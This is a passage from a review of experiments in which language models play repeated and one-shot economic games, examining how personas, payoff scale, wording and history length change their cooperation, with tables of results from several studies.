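| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order of the personas makes sense in both games. The competitive personas cooperated less than the selfish ones in the dilemma, which is reasonable for a player who wants to beat its partner and not just earn money. In the dictator game, the difference between the altruistic and cooperative personas was not statistically significant. Phelps and Russell excluded the minority of cases where the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

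The personas did less well at responding to their partners. Phelps and Russell programmed four kinds of partner. One always cooperated and one always defected. The other two played tit-for-tat, copying the player's previous move, with one opening by cooperating and the other by defecting.

The cooperative personas clearly cooperated less with a constant defector than with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating. In the three versions of GPT-3.5, their odds of cooperating (the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting) with the constant defector were between 0.15 and 0.28 times their odds with that tit-for-tat partner. When the tit-for-tat partner opened by defecting, the ratio was about 0.91 in all three versions, and the difference wasn't significant.

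A player that responds to its partner's moves should treat a constant defector very differently from a tit-for-tat partner that opens by defecting. Suppose the persona plays tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Against the constant defector, it cooperates only in the first of six rounds. Against the tit-for-tat partner, it cooperates in rounds one, three and five, while the partner cooperates in rounds two, four and six. The persona's odds of cooperating are therefore 1 to 5 against the constant defector and 1 to 1 against the tit-for-tat partner, which gives an odds ratio of 0.2.

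The model seems to have responded to how the game opened and too little to whether the partner was answering its moves. A player who never forgives a defection would also treat the two partners alike, but that explanation fits poorly because the cooperative personas forgave constant defectors more than Phelps and Russell had predicted. The failure is partial, since the personas did react to partners who cooperated from the start.

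The selfish personas in the two older versions of GPT-3.5 also cooperated less with defectors, while those in the newest version barely responded to the partner. The altruistic personas in the newest version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner, as one would expect of an altruist.

### Personas in newer models

In an extra experiment for *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi and colleagues had models play well-known people. A player in the role of Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, and a player in the role of Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. These choices fit the characters, but the characters are so extreme that their names alone suggest how to play, and a model could get both roles right without considering the payoffs.

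Han and colleagues tested plainer personas in 2026 and got much worse results. They had five commercial models each play ten rounds of the interrogation dilemma against a copy of itself, in all five languages. They gave each player a one-line personality, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", without telling it which one its partner had.

The table shows how much more often each model cooperated when assigned a cooperative personality than when assigned a selfish one, averaged over payoffs from 0.25 to 1,000 times their original size. With payoffs below that range, all five models cooperated more when assigned the selfish personality.

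| Model | Effect of the cooperative persona, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +2 (not significant) |
| Grok 4.20 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −68 |

Han and colleagues don't know why Qwen and Grok went the wrong way. The faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts are an obvious possible cause, because a player who mistakes the penalties for rewards will show exactly this reversal. The results weight the five languages equally, so we can work out how much the fault could explain. If the effect in Arabic and Chinese were −100 points, the worst possible, Grok's average of −30 would imply an average of +16 in the other three languages, so the fault could account for its whole reversal. Even then, Qwen's other three languages would have to average about −46, so the fault can't be the only cause of its reversal. Qwen may have misread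 the penalties in the correct prompts too.

Another possibility, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the story affected how models read the word "cooperative." In an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect is often one who talks to the police, which in the usual telling of the dilemma means defecting. The options had neutral labels, but a model that recognized the story might have taken the word to mean cooperating with the police instead of the other suspect. That would be a misunderstanding of the instruction and would be little evidence of whether the model could compute the payoffs.

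Han and colleagues also compared how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected, and made the same comparison for the model's own previous move. The model's own move mattered more in all five models, though only slightly more for Claude. Four models cooperated more after a partner had cooperated. Qwen cooperated less, so it responded to both the persona and the partner in the opposite direction from what would be expected.

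## Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues' study, the source of the reversed personas in the previous section, was mainly about payoff scale. They took the interrogation dilemma from *FAIRGAME* and multiplied every penalty by the same number, leaving the words of the prompt alone. A translation or a new story can change what a reader takes the game to mean, but here only the printed numbers change. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had rescaled the payoffs at one step of their ladder, which did not end the larger models' cooperation. Han and colleagues tried ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000.

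*More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and smaller version of the work, tested three payoff scales and found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large often defected more when the penalties shrank to a tenth. The later version covers newer models and many more games, and its results are messier.

### The same dilemma at three sizes

The penalties for one player in one round look like this at three of the ten scales:

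| Outcome for the player | Scale 0.1 | Scale 1 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Both defect | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Lower scores are better. At scale 1, the conventional *FAIRGAME* version, defecting saves 2 or 4 points, depending on the other player's choice. It saves 0.2 or 0.4 at scale 0.1 and 20 or 40 at scale 10, so defecting is the dominant choice at every scale.

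The five models from the persona comparison played at every scale, in all five languages, and with all four pairings of the cooperative and selfish personas. Ten repeats of every combination gave 10,000 games and 200,000 choices.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are their makers' small, cheap models, and Grok 4.20 ran in a version that doesn't reason before answering. The models also wrote only about two tokens per choice, or 80,000 tokens for one model's full set of 40,000 choices. The results are from quick answers by mostly low-cost models, and a stronger model that could reason before answering might do better.

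### Why the predicted effect is exactly zero

Game theory predicts that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number won't change how much players cooperate. Most framing experiments have no such exact prediction to test. Nobody can say, for example, by how many points cooperation should rise when the players are described as two friends instead of two executives.

Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change the best replies of a player who wants the lowest expected total penalty. This is true over one round or ten, and whatever the player believes about its partner, as long as the rescaling doesn't change those beliefs. It is also true for an altruist who counts part of the partner's penalty as its own, because that part is multiplied by the same number.

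The prediction fails if the player cares about something that doesn't scale with the payoffs. Suppose a player feels that betraying a partner is as bad as a 1-point penalty, whatever the scale. At scale 1 it still defects, because defecting reduces its penalty by at least 2 points. At scale 0.1 it cooperates, because defecting reduces its penalty by at most 0.4 points. Such a player understands the game but fails the invariance test in a particular direction, by cooperating more when the penalties are small.

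Random mistakes could also break the prediction. If a player picks the worse option more often when less is at stake, its cooperation rate should move towards 50% as the payoffs shrink, whether it started above or below.

### How far each model moved

The table gives cooperation rates in percent at five of the ten scales, followed by the lowest and highest rates over all ten. Each model's rate at each scale is based on 200 games.

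| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Lowest and highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 37.1, 45.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 39.9, 49.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 68.2, 87.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 43.8, 68.0 | 24.3 |
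| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 27.4, 91.0 | 63.6 |
| Average of the five | 47.7 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 47.7, 63.1 | 15.4 |

Grok mostly defected when the largest penalty was 0.1 and cooperated 91% of the time when it was 20. Claude barely moved.

A range is a maximum minus a minimum, so chance alone can make it positive even for a player whose true rate never changes. To see how large a range chance produces, Han and colleagues ran a permutation test. For each model, they shuffled the scale labels among its 2,000 games and recomputed the range, repeating this 2,000 times. They kept the two players in each game under the same label. If the scale made no difference, the range from the real labels should be similar to the shuffled ones.

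For four models, none of the 2,000 shuffles gave a range as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.0005, the lowest this test can return. For Claude, about four shuffles did, so the p-value is 0.0025. All five models therefore responded to the scale, but the significant results differ greatly. Claude's range was 8 points, and chance alone would typically produce a range of about 5, given the uncertainty in its rates.

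Neither explanation described above fits the larger changes in cooperation. A fixed dislike of betrayal predicts the most cooperation at the smallest scales, where Grok and GPT cooperated least. Random slips predict rates near 50% at scale 0.01, where Gemini cooperated 79% of the time and Grok 27%.

Grok's rate doesn't rise smoothly either. It was 82% at scale 0.25, 63% at 0.5, 81% at 1, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. Grok may have recognized the penalties at scale 0.5, which are 0, 1, 3 and 5, as in the textbook dilemma, but that wouldn't explain why its rate fell almost as low at 100, where the numbers aren't familiar.

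Much of the effect appeared on the first move. Grok's opening cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points across the scales and Gemini's by 37, compared with 62 and 19 in the later rounds. Opening rates are based on fewer choices, so they vary more by chance. But a first move can't depend on anything the partner has done, so the scale must affect it through the model's reading of the prompt.

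### What the average hides

Between scales 0.01 and 0.1, Grok's cooperation rose by 17 points and GPT's by 10, while Gemini's fell by 10. The average in the bottom row of the table rose by 3, which doesn't match the change in any single model.

Across the ten scales, the five models' average cooperation rate has a range of 15 points, while the individual models have a mean range of 25. In six of the ten pairs of models, the curves are negatively correlated, so one model tends to cooperate more at scales where the other cooperates less. The correlation between GPT and Qwen is −0.72. Running more games would only measure the misleading average more precisely.

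Han and colleagues also divided the variation among the 250 combinations of model, language and scale into its sources. The model accounted for 45% and the payoff scale alone for 6%. Differences in how the models responded to scale accounted for 18%, three times as much as scale alone. Without Grok, the effect of scale alone falls to under 1% and is no longer significant, though each of the other four models still responded to scale. Someone who saw only a curve pooled across models might conclude that larger penalties make language models somewhat more cooperative, which is false of Qwen and Gemini.

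### Told to be selfish, and more cooperative

The effect of the personas also changed with the scale. The table shows the effect of the cooperative persona at five of the scales, in percentage points. A negative number means players told to be selfish cooperated more.

| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.25 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −21.1 | −23.2 | +20.6 | +17.9 | +21.1 |
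| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −33.5 | −57.8 | +12.2 | +24.1 | +23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −17.2 | −9.8 | +1.5 | −5.3 | +10.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | −45.4 | −42.8 | −26.3 | −32.3 | −23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −90.1 | −92.2 | −81.1 | −70.2 | −56.6 |

At the two smallest scales, where no printed penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Grok and Qwen did so at every scale. From 0.25 upward, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told to be selfish. For GPT, the effect roughly disappeared at larger scales.

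Han and colleagues also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same games, but reported it only in an appendix because Google had marked it as a preview and might replace it. It had the smallest range of all the models, 7 points, and its cooperative persona raised cooperation by 55 to 71 points at every scale. So the reversal at small scales is common among these models but not universal.

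Claude and Gemini's switch between the 0.1 and 0.25 scales is puzzling, because the penalties only went from 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Han and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity of "cooperative" in an interrogation misled Grok and Qwen, but the word is equally ambiguous at every scale, so this can't explain the switch.

They also suggest that small numbers have less influence relative to the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the story and the persona. That would make each model's usual response to the persona stronger at small scales. This fits Qwen and Grok well, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite of their usual response.

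A simpler possibility is that fractions make some models more likely to mistake the penalties for rewards, which would produce the observed reversal of the persona effect. If so, the reversal comes from misreading the payoffs and is weak evidence about the models' preferences. The faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts may have contributed, but they can't be the whole cause. Even if they had the largest possible effect, Gemini's other three languages would still have to average about −30 at scale 0.1.

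### English, French and the faulty prompts

The Arabic and Chinese prompts kept their conflicting goal at all ten scales. This mistake makes it unfair to compare Arabic with English. Comparing scales within Arabic is still fair because the mistake is the same at each one, though it might matter more at some scales than at others.

The largest effect doesn't depend on the faulty prompts. In English, Grok cooperated in 14% of rounds at scale 0.01 and in essentially all rounds at scales 10 and 1,000. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English, while Claude was most sensitive in French, with a range of 31 points.

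When the scale increased from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rose from 45% to 86% in English but fell from 75% to 55% in French, although both prompts state the goal correctly. Had Han and colleagues used only English, they would have reported that larger penalties make GPT more cooperative, and they would have reported the opposite had they used only French.

Each combination of model, language and scale was tested in only 40 games, so some of the smaller ranges, such as Qwen's 8 points in French, may be mostly noise. A 41-point gap is too large to be mostly noise.

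### What ten rounds reveal about strategy

Two models can cooperate equally often for different reasons, one by cooperating in half its games and the other by alternating within each game. Han and colleagues therefore compared every player's ten moves with four textbook strategies:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after either of the two better outcomes and switches after either of the two worse ones

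When a player's moves fit exactly one strategy, the label follows by logic, but often they fit several. A player who cooperated for ten rounds with a steady cooperator might be following any of the strategies except always defect, and it is impossible to tell which from those ten rounds. When no strategy fits, a neural network picks the nearest one. Han and colleagues trained it on artificial games with known strategies.

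The network was right 98% of the time on artificial games with few random errors and 81% of the time when a fifth of the moves were errors. Claude and GPT strayed from the nearest strategy in about two rounds out of ten, so their play was about as irregular as the games on which the network was less accurate. The network assigned 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay, lose-shift labels to play that fit none of the strategies. A rise in tit-for-tat labels therefore means that some irregular play looked more like tit-for-tat than like the other three strategies.

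The labels for unconditional play are more reliable. At scale 0.01, 67% of Grok's players looked most like constant defectors and 18% like constant cooperators. At scale 1,000, the shares were 9% and 79%. GPT shifted in the same direction, but by less.

Han and colleagues also report that the models followed the textbook strategies less closely as the penalties grew. Qwen, for example, went from an average of 0.3 moves out of ten that broke the nearest strategy to 1.1. A second measure, the share of players matching exactly one strategy, is less reliable because steady mutual cooperation matches three strategies and so isn't counted. This is probably why Grok's share fell from 53% at the smallest scale to 16% at the largest, even though its play came closer to the textbook strategies overall.

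Han and colleagues compared the models with a simulated population in which players copy strategies that score better. The payoff scale matters there because larger gaps in score make copying more reliable. Constant defectors made up 27% of the population at scale 0.01 and practically all of it at 100. The share of the models' players that looked like constant defectors instead fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest. But the models weren't copying anyone, so the simulation doesn't predict how they should play, and Han and colleagues treat the gap as descriptive.

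### Small numbers, or unfamiliar ones

Multiplying penalties by 0.01 changes both their size and how they appear as text, and a model could be reacting to either. The number 20 is a common token, while 0.2 splits into several tokens and rarely appears as a payoff.

Han and colleagues ran one small test of whether Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite responds to the size of the penalties or to how they are printed. Printing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimals both times, changed it by almost 10. An extra zero is therefore unlikely to explain Gemini's response, but the test covers only one model and one kind of formatting. Writing the penalties out in words would be a stronger test.

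The interrogation story adds a complication, because the earlier version of the study gives the penalties as years in prison. At scale 0.01, mutual cooperation would cost each prisoner about a week, and at scale 1,000 it would cost 2,000 years. To anyone who takes the story literally, 2,000 years and 6,000 years are the same life sentence, so rescaling has changed the game. This can't explain the models' behaviour at 1,000, because the only way to avoid a life sentence is then to defect on a cooperator, and Grok still cooperated 87% of the time. But the predicted effect of rescaling is zero only for a reader who treats the penalties as points.

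The design also lacks a version without numbers, in which the prompt would say only that defecting on a cooperator is the best outcome, mutual cooperation the second best, and so on. This version would show whether the models play differently because of the size of the numbers or because there are numbers at all.

### How people respond to bigger numbers

An experimenter can increase payoffs by printing bigger numbers while keeping the money the same, or by paying more money. Only the first is a pure change of scale.

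In *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, Furlong and Opfer (2009) reported that people fail this test. Changing the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 dollars to 300 cents raised cooperation from under 10% to around 30%. Changing it from 3 cents to 3 dollars, a real increase that leaves the number at 3, had no effect. They argued that the mind represents numbers on a logarithmic scale, so 300 seems closer to 500 than 3 does to 5. Their participants played for pretend money against an opponent who used tit-for-tat.

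Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, couldn't reproduce this effect. In their first experiment, 114 people played for real money. The payoffs were shown either in large numbers of points or in numbers a hundred times smaller, with each point worth a hundred times more. The opening cooperation rate was 58% with the large numbers and 65% with the small ones. This difference could be due to chance, and it was in the opposite direction to the original finding. They then repeated the original experiment with its own software and about 100 people. Cooperation was 8 or 9 percentage points higher with the large numbers, but the difference wasn't significant. A small effect remains possible, but not one close to the size of the original.

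The fairest comparison between the models and people is the step from scale 1 to scale 100, which is also a hundredfold change in whole numbers. Claude, Gemini and Qwen moved by less than 5 points and GPT by 9, no more than the people did. Only Grok, which fell by 16 points, clearly moved further. The models' large violations are mostly at fractional payoffs, and these human experiments don't show how people would play for 0.02 points.

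Raising the real money at stake usually has modest effects too. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 experiments with 3,233 participants. Larger sums had almost no effect on the share offered in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations) and only slightly reduced the share given away in the dictator game (0.14 standard deviations). *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* were more likely to steal when the prize was relatively large.

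The effect is much stronger when one person sees several stakes. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) let people keep a sum or give it to a partner, who received double. Among 479 residents of the Tokyo area, 85% gave when the sum was 300 yen, and three quarters of those who kept 1,500 yen had given the 300. People cooperated more at the lower stakes even when they knew their partner had cooperated, so fear of exploitation can't explain the difference. A second experiment, with 162 students and sums of 100, 200 and 400 yen, showed the same pattern, which suggests that the relative size of the stakes mattered rather than the absolute amount.

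Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that some people will give up money to keep a good conscience when the amount is small. These people are like the player described earlier who has a fixed dislike of betrayal, except that the amount they will give up to avoid it depends on what else is on offer.

### Language models in the students' place

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated the student experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They told 400 simulated participants per model to imagine being a Japanese college student, and had each one play three games against different partners, with 100, 200 and 400 yen at stake.

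| Stake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 52.7% | 8.4% | 56.9% |
| 200 yen | 59.6% | 8.8% | 60.4% |
| 400 yen | 63.7% | 7.4% | 64.7% |

Students gave less as the stakes rose. GPT-3.5 and Gemini instead gave more, while GPT-4 kept its money nearly every time.

The order of the games mattered more than the stakes. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever stake came first. Polachek and colleagues warn that this could look like an effect of the stakes. Their design allows for that, because it used only four of the six possible orders and always put the 100-yen game first or last. The 200-yen and 400-yen games had the same mix of positions, so comparing them is fairer. Cooperation rose by only about 4 points between them in GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which could be due to chance.

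## Retaliation and forgiveness when a repeated game is redescribed

Polachek and colleagues' simulated students met a new partner in every game, so they had nobody to reward or punish. A model that plays many rounds with one partner has a harder task, because it must read the record of earlier rounds, work out how the partner behaves, and base its next move on what the partner did. Game theorists call this last step reciprocity. A player retaliates when it answers a defection with a defection, and forgives when it later cooperates again.

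Reciprocity makes overall cooperation rates harder to interpret. Suppose two players both follow grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Over ten rounds they cooperate 100% of the time. Now suppose a new wording makes the first player defect in round one only. The second player then defects from round two onward, the first defects from round three onward, and each cooperates only once. One changed move has cut the cooperation rate to 10%, although neither player's rule for responding has changed. The 76-point swing that Ye and colleagues found in a ten-round dilemma may be partly due to this effect. A fairer test of invariance would check whether a player responds to the same history in the same way under both wordings.

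### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. The prompts listed the payoffs without a story and called the options F and J. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs T, R, P and S were 10, 8, 5 and 0. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

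GPT-4 cooperated with this partner in the first round and then defected in the remaining nine. It earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout, because its partner, a program, never retaliated. But GPT-4's retaliation cut the pair's combined score from 154 to 100.

Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in every round and earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by defecting. It exploited only the partner that had defected first, as grim trigger would.

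When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the highest-scoring reply to that strategy. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating, from round three according to the 2023 preprint. Both additions go beyond rewording because they give GPT-4 a reason to play differently, but they do show that its retaliation wasn't automatic.

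GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, which had the same payoffs as in *FAIRGAME*. A player earns 10 points when both choose that player's favourite and 7 when both choose the partner's. People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a program that alternated. GPT-4 stubbornly chose its own favourite every time, matched in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85.

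### Which rewordings changed the pattern

Akata and colleagues then repeated both games with different presentations. The table lists their checks and whether GPT-4 still did not forgive in the dilemma and still did not alternate in the Battle of the Sexes. A dash means they report no such check for that game.

| What changed | Refusal to forgive | Failure to alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Persisted | Persisted |
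| Letters naming the options | Persisted | Persisted |
| Points, dollars or coins | Persisted, except in two versions with coins | Persisted |
| Two cover stories | Persisted | Persisted |
| An explicit goal in the prompt | Persisted | – |
| More rounds | Persisted | – |
| Outcomes in words instead of numbers | Persisted | – |
| Payoffs shifted step by step towards the other option | – | Persisted, with a different favourite |

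The cover stories for the Battle of the Sexes were a cooking competition and a collaborative project. In the last check, GPT-4 switched to the other option once the payoffs favoured it, so its choice followed the payoffs. It still never took turns, so its failure to coordinate persisted.

Akata and colleagues conclude that the refusal to forgive doesn't depend on the prompt, which is nearly right. GPT-4 and its partner cooperated together in at most a tenth of the rounds in all but two combinations of letters and units. Both exceptions used coins, and it's unclear why coins should differ from dollars.

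This stability is compatible with the large effect of Lorè and Heydari's friends story on GPT-4, although the results differ. Their prompt also changed the model's goal, and they measured a single opening choice, while these checks measured the reply to a defection. A story could well change a player's opening choice without changing its reply to a defection.

One reason for caution is that Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes mild preferences look fixed. A rewording could therefore greatly change a model's odds of choosing each move without changing the results.

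Akata and colleagues also tried several smaller open models, including versions of Falcon and Llama 2, but left them out of the main study because they picked the first option listed more than 95% of the time, whichever option that was.

### Knowing the pattern and acting on it

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 failed to alternate because it never noticed its partner taking turns. They asked it to predict the partner's next move, and it predicted the alternation correctly from round five when playing and from round three when reading the record of someone else's game.

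Asking for a prediction before each move also improved GPT-4's play. Akata and colleagues report that with this prompt it matched the alternating program in 80% of rounds, up from 50%. They then had 195 people play both games against one of the two versions. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored more against the version that predicted first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their scores were about the same, though mutual cooperation was slightly more common.

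Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested understanding more directly. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in a 100-round dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and replaced the request for a move with a question that has a correct answer. The questions came in three groups:

- the rules, such as the lowest payoff available in a round, or what a player earns for a given pair of moves
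- the history, such as what a player did in round five
- the running state, such as how many times a player has cooperated and its total score

They asked these questions in every round of three games against a random player. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%. When an earlier version of the prompt left out the running totals, Llama 2 did much worse on the questions about counts and scores. Adding the totals made its answers almost perfect. So the final accuracy on these questions partly measures whether a model can copy a number from the prompt, which is easier than keeping track of a game.

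Models with similar scores played very differently. Fontana and colleagues paired each model with partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it almost always did too. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40% of the time, and switched to mostly cooperating when the partner's rate was somewhere above 60%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20–40% of rounds with partners that usually defected.

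When a partner ignores the model's moves, defecting earns more in every round, as in a one-shot dilemma. The models didn't know their partners were like this, but 100 rounds is long enough to find out. Llama 2 could recite the payoffs but still cooperated with partners when defecting would have earned it more. It may have preferred to cooperate, or it may not have worked out that defecting paid better, and its answers to the comprehension questions don't show which. Fontana and colleagues don't report a correlation between comprehension scores and play, and one based on three models would have meant little.

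The amount of history in the prompt also changed Llama 2's play. Against a partner that always defected, it settled into defecting within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full record, it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. The full record added only more defections by the partner, so a sensible player had no reason to start cooperating again. The other two models played similarly with either record. Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round record for the rest of the study because it produced the sensible response, so their main results describe Llama 2 under a favourable prompt.

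Comprehension questions can mislead in both directions. Sobotka and colleagues' probes showed that models often hold better estimates in their hidden states than they can report, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. A correct estimate may also have little effect on the choice. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the hidden states towards a particular belief about the opponent, the models' actions changed only slightly. Writing the belief into the prompt affected the actions more but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

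The estimates also gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and over long games they drifted away from Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence. Too much weight on the first round could by itself make a model slow to forgive an early defection, but this is a conjecture, because the opponents in these games played fixed strategies and didn't reciprocate. Separately from their beliefs, some models consistently preferred one action letter, which explains part of their poor play.

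### How newer models respond to each outcome

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked for a model's reply to every possible outcome of the previous round, which avoided the problem with overall rates. The prompt used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, called the cooperative option L and the other R, and never named the game. The table shows how often four of the five models cooperated in 50 trials of each situation.

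| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, always opened by cooperating, and it cooperated in 27 of 50 trials after it had exploited its partner. GPT-4o's replies match grim trigger, the strategy that GPT-4 seemed to follow in Akata and colleagues' experiment with different letters and payoffs. The other models mostly retaliated too, but they differed in how they returned to cooperation. Claude retaliated for one round and then cooperated again.

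Minor changes to the prompt altered some of these rules. Pal and colleagues replaced the statement that the game would last "several rounds" with a fixed chance of ending after each one. Even at 1%, which implies about 100 rounds and gives almost no reason to change strategy, Llama switched from its forgiving rule to grim trigger. Claude kept the same rule even at 50%, although it had good reason to change because the game should then last only two rounds on average, leaving little time to benefit from cooperation. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance of ending rose, which fits the incentives.

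According to Pal and colleagues, the supplement to Akata and colleagues' paper reports that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending. GPT-4o did not, so the two models are only partly alike.

Claude's forgiveness also depended on how much history the prompt contained. After a round of mutual cooperation, it always cooperated if it saw only that round. If it saw two rounds, and the partner had exploited it in the earlier one, it defected. The longer record contains relevant information, so this isn't a failure of invariance. But a strategy measured from one round of history may not predict how the model will play a full game.

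When the five models played each other for exactly ten rounds, four cooperated to the end and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Defecting in a known last round earns more whatever the partner does, so the other four either missed a simple calculation or had some other reason for cooperating.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which used neutral labels and showed the full history, found a similar split in later models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Claude cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected. Its overall cooperation rate of 71.5%, the highest of the 25 models, therefore depends heavily on who it played.

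### Adding a goal, or hunger

Pal and colleagues also added one sentence at a time to their prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost always, and "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Like the personas, these sentences give the model a new goal, so the changes in behavior are weak evidence about framing.

Two of the nine sentences come closer to rewording the prompt. The original prompt already says that the model's final reward is its total number of points, so adding "Maximize your own number of points" should change little. Yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. Against grim trigger, which retaliates by defecting for the rest of the game, constant defection earns 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards, while constant cooperation earns 3 a round and is ahead by the third round. The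 models seem to have taken the sentence as a cue to be selfish, without working out what a selfish player should do over many rounds.

The other sentence, "Play like a pro", made Claude and Llama less forgiving and barely affected the rest.

*Words Matter* (Kořínek and Štekerová, 2026) reports larger shifts in a 25-round dilemma played by Mistral, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3. The payoffs stayed the same while the prompt was neutral, positively worded or about hunger. The prompt had a significant effect in 13 of the 16 pairings of models. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the hunger prompt raised it by up to 80. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were very sensitive to the wording, while Llama 3.2 hardly responded.

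The 80 points are weak evidence of a framing effect, because hunger may change the stakes. Suppose a player needs 2 points a round to survive and cares about nothing else. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it survives whenever its partner cooperates and starves whenever its partner defects, whatever it does. Defecting then has no advantage in a single round, and over 25 rounds the player has a strong reason to keep its partner cooperating. A model that read the prompt this way would be right to cooperate more, even though the printed payoffs were the same. The smaller effect of positive wording is harder to explain this way.

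### When "cooperate" is the selfish choice

Reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat begin with a cooperative move, so a player needs to know which move that is. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tests this knowledge by swapping the names of the two moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the swapped version, both players serve one year if both "defect" and three years if both "cooperate", and a player who "cooperates" while the other "defects" goes free. The selfish move is now called "cooperate", so a player who wants to begin with the cooperative move should choose "defect".

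Ong ran both versions with three wordings. The first named the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The second dropped the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition with options X and Y, in which players lose dollars. The table shows the percentage of first moves that were "defect" (Y in the third wording) before and after the swap, in 20 runs of each version.

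| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |

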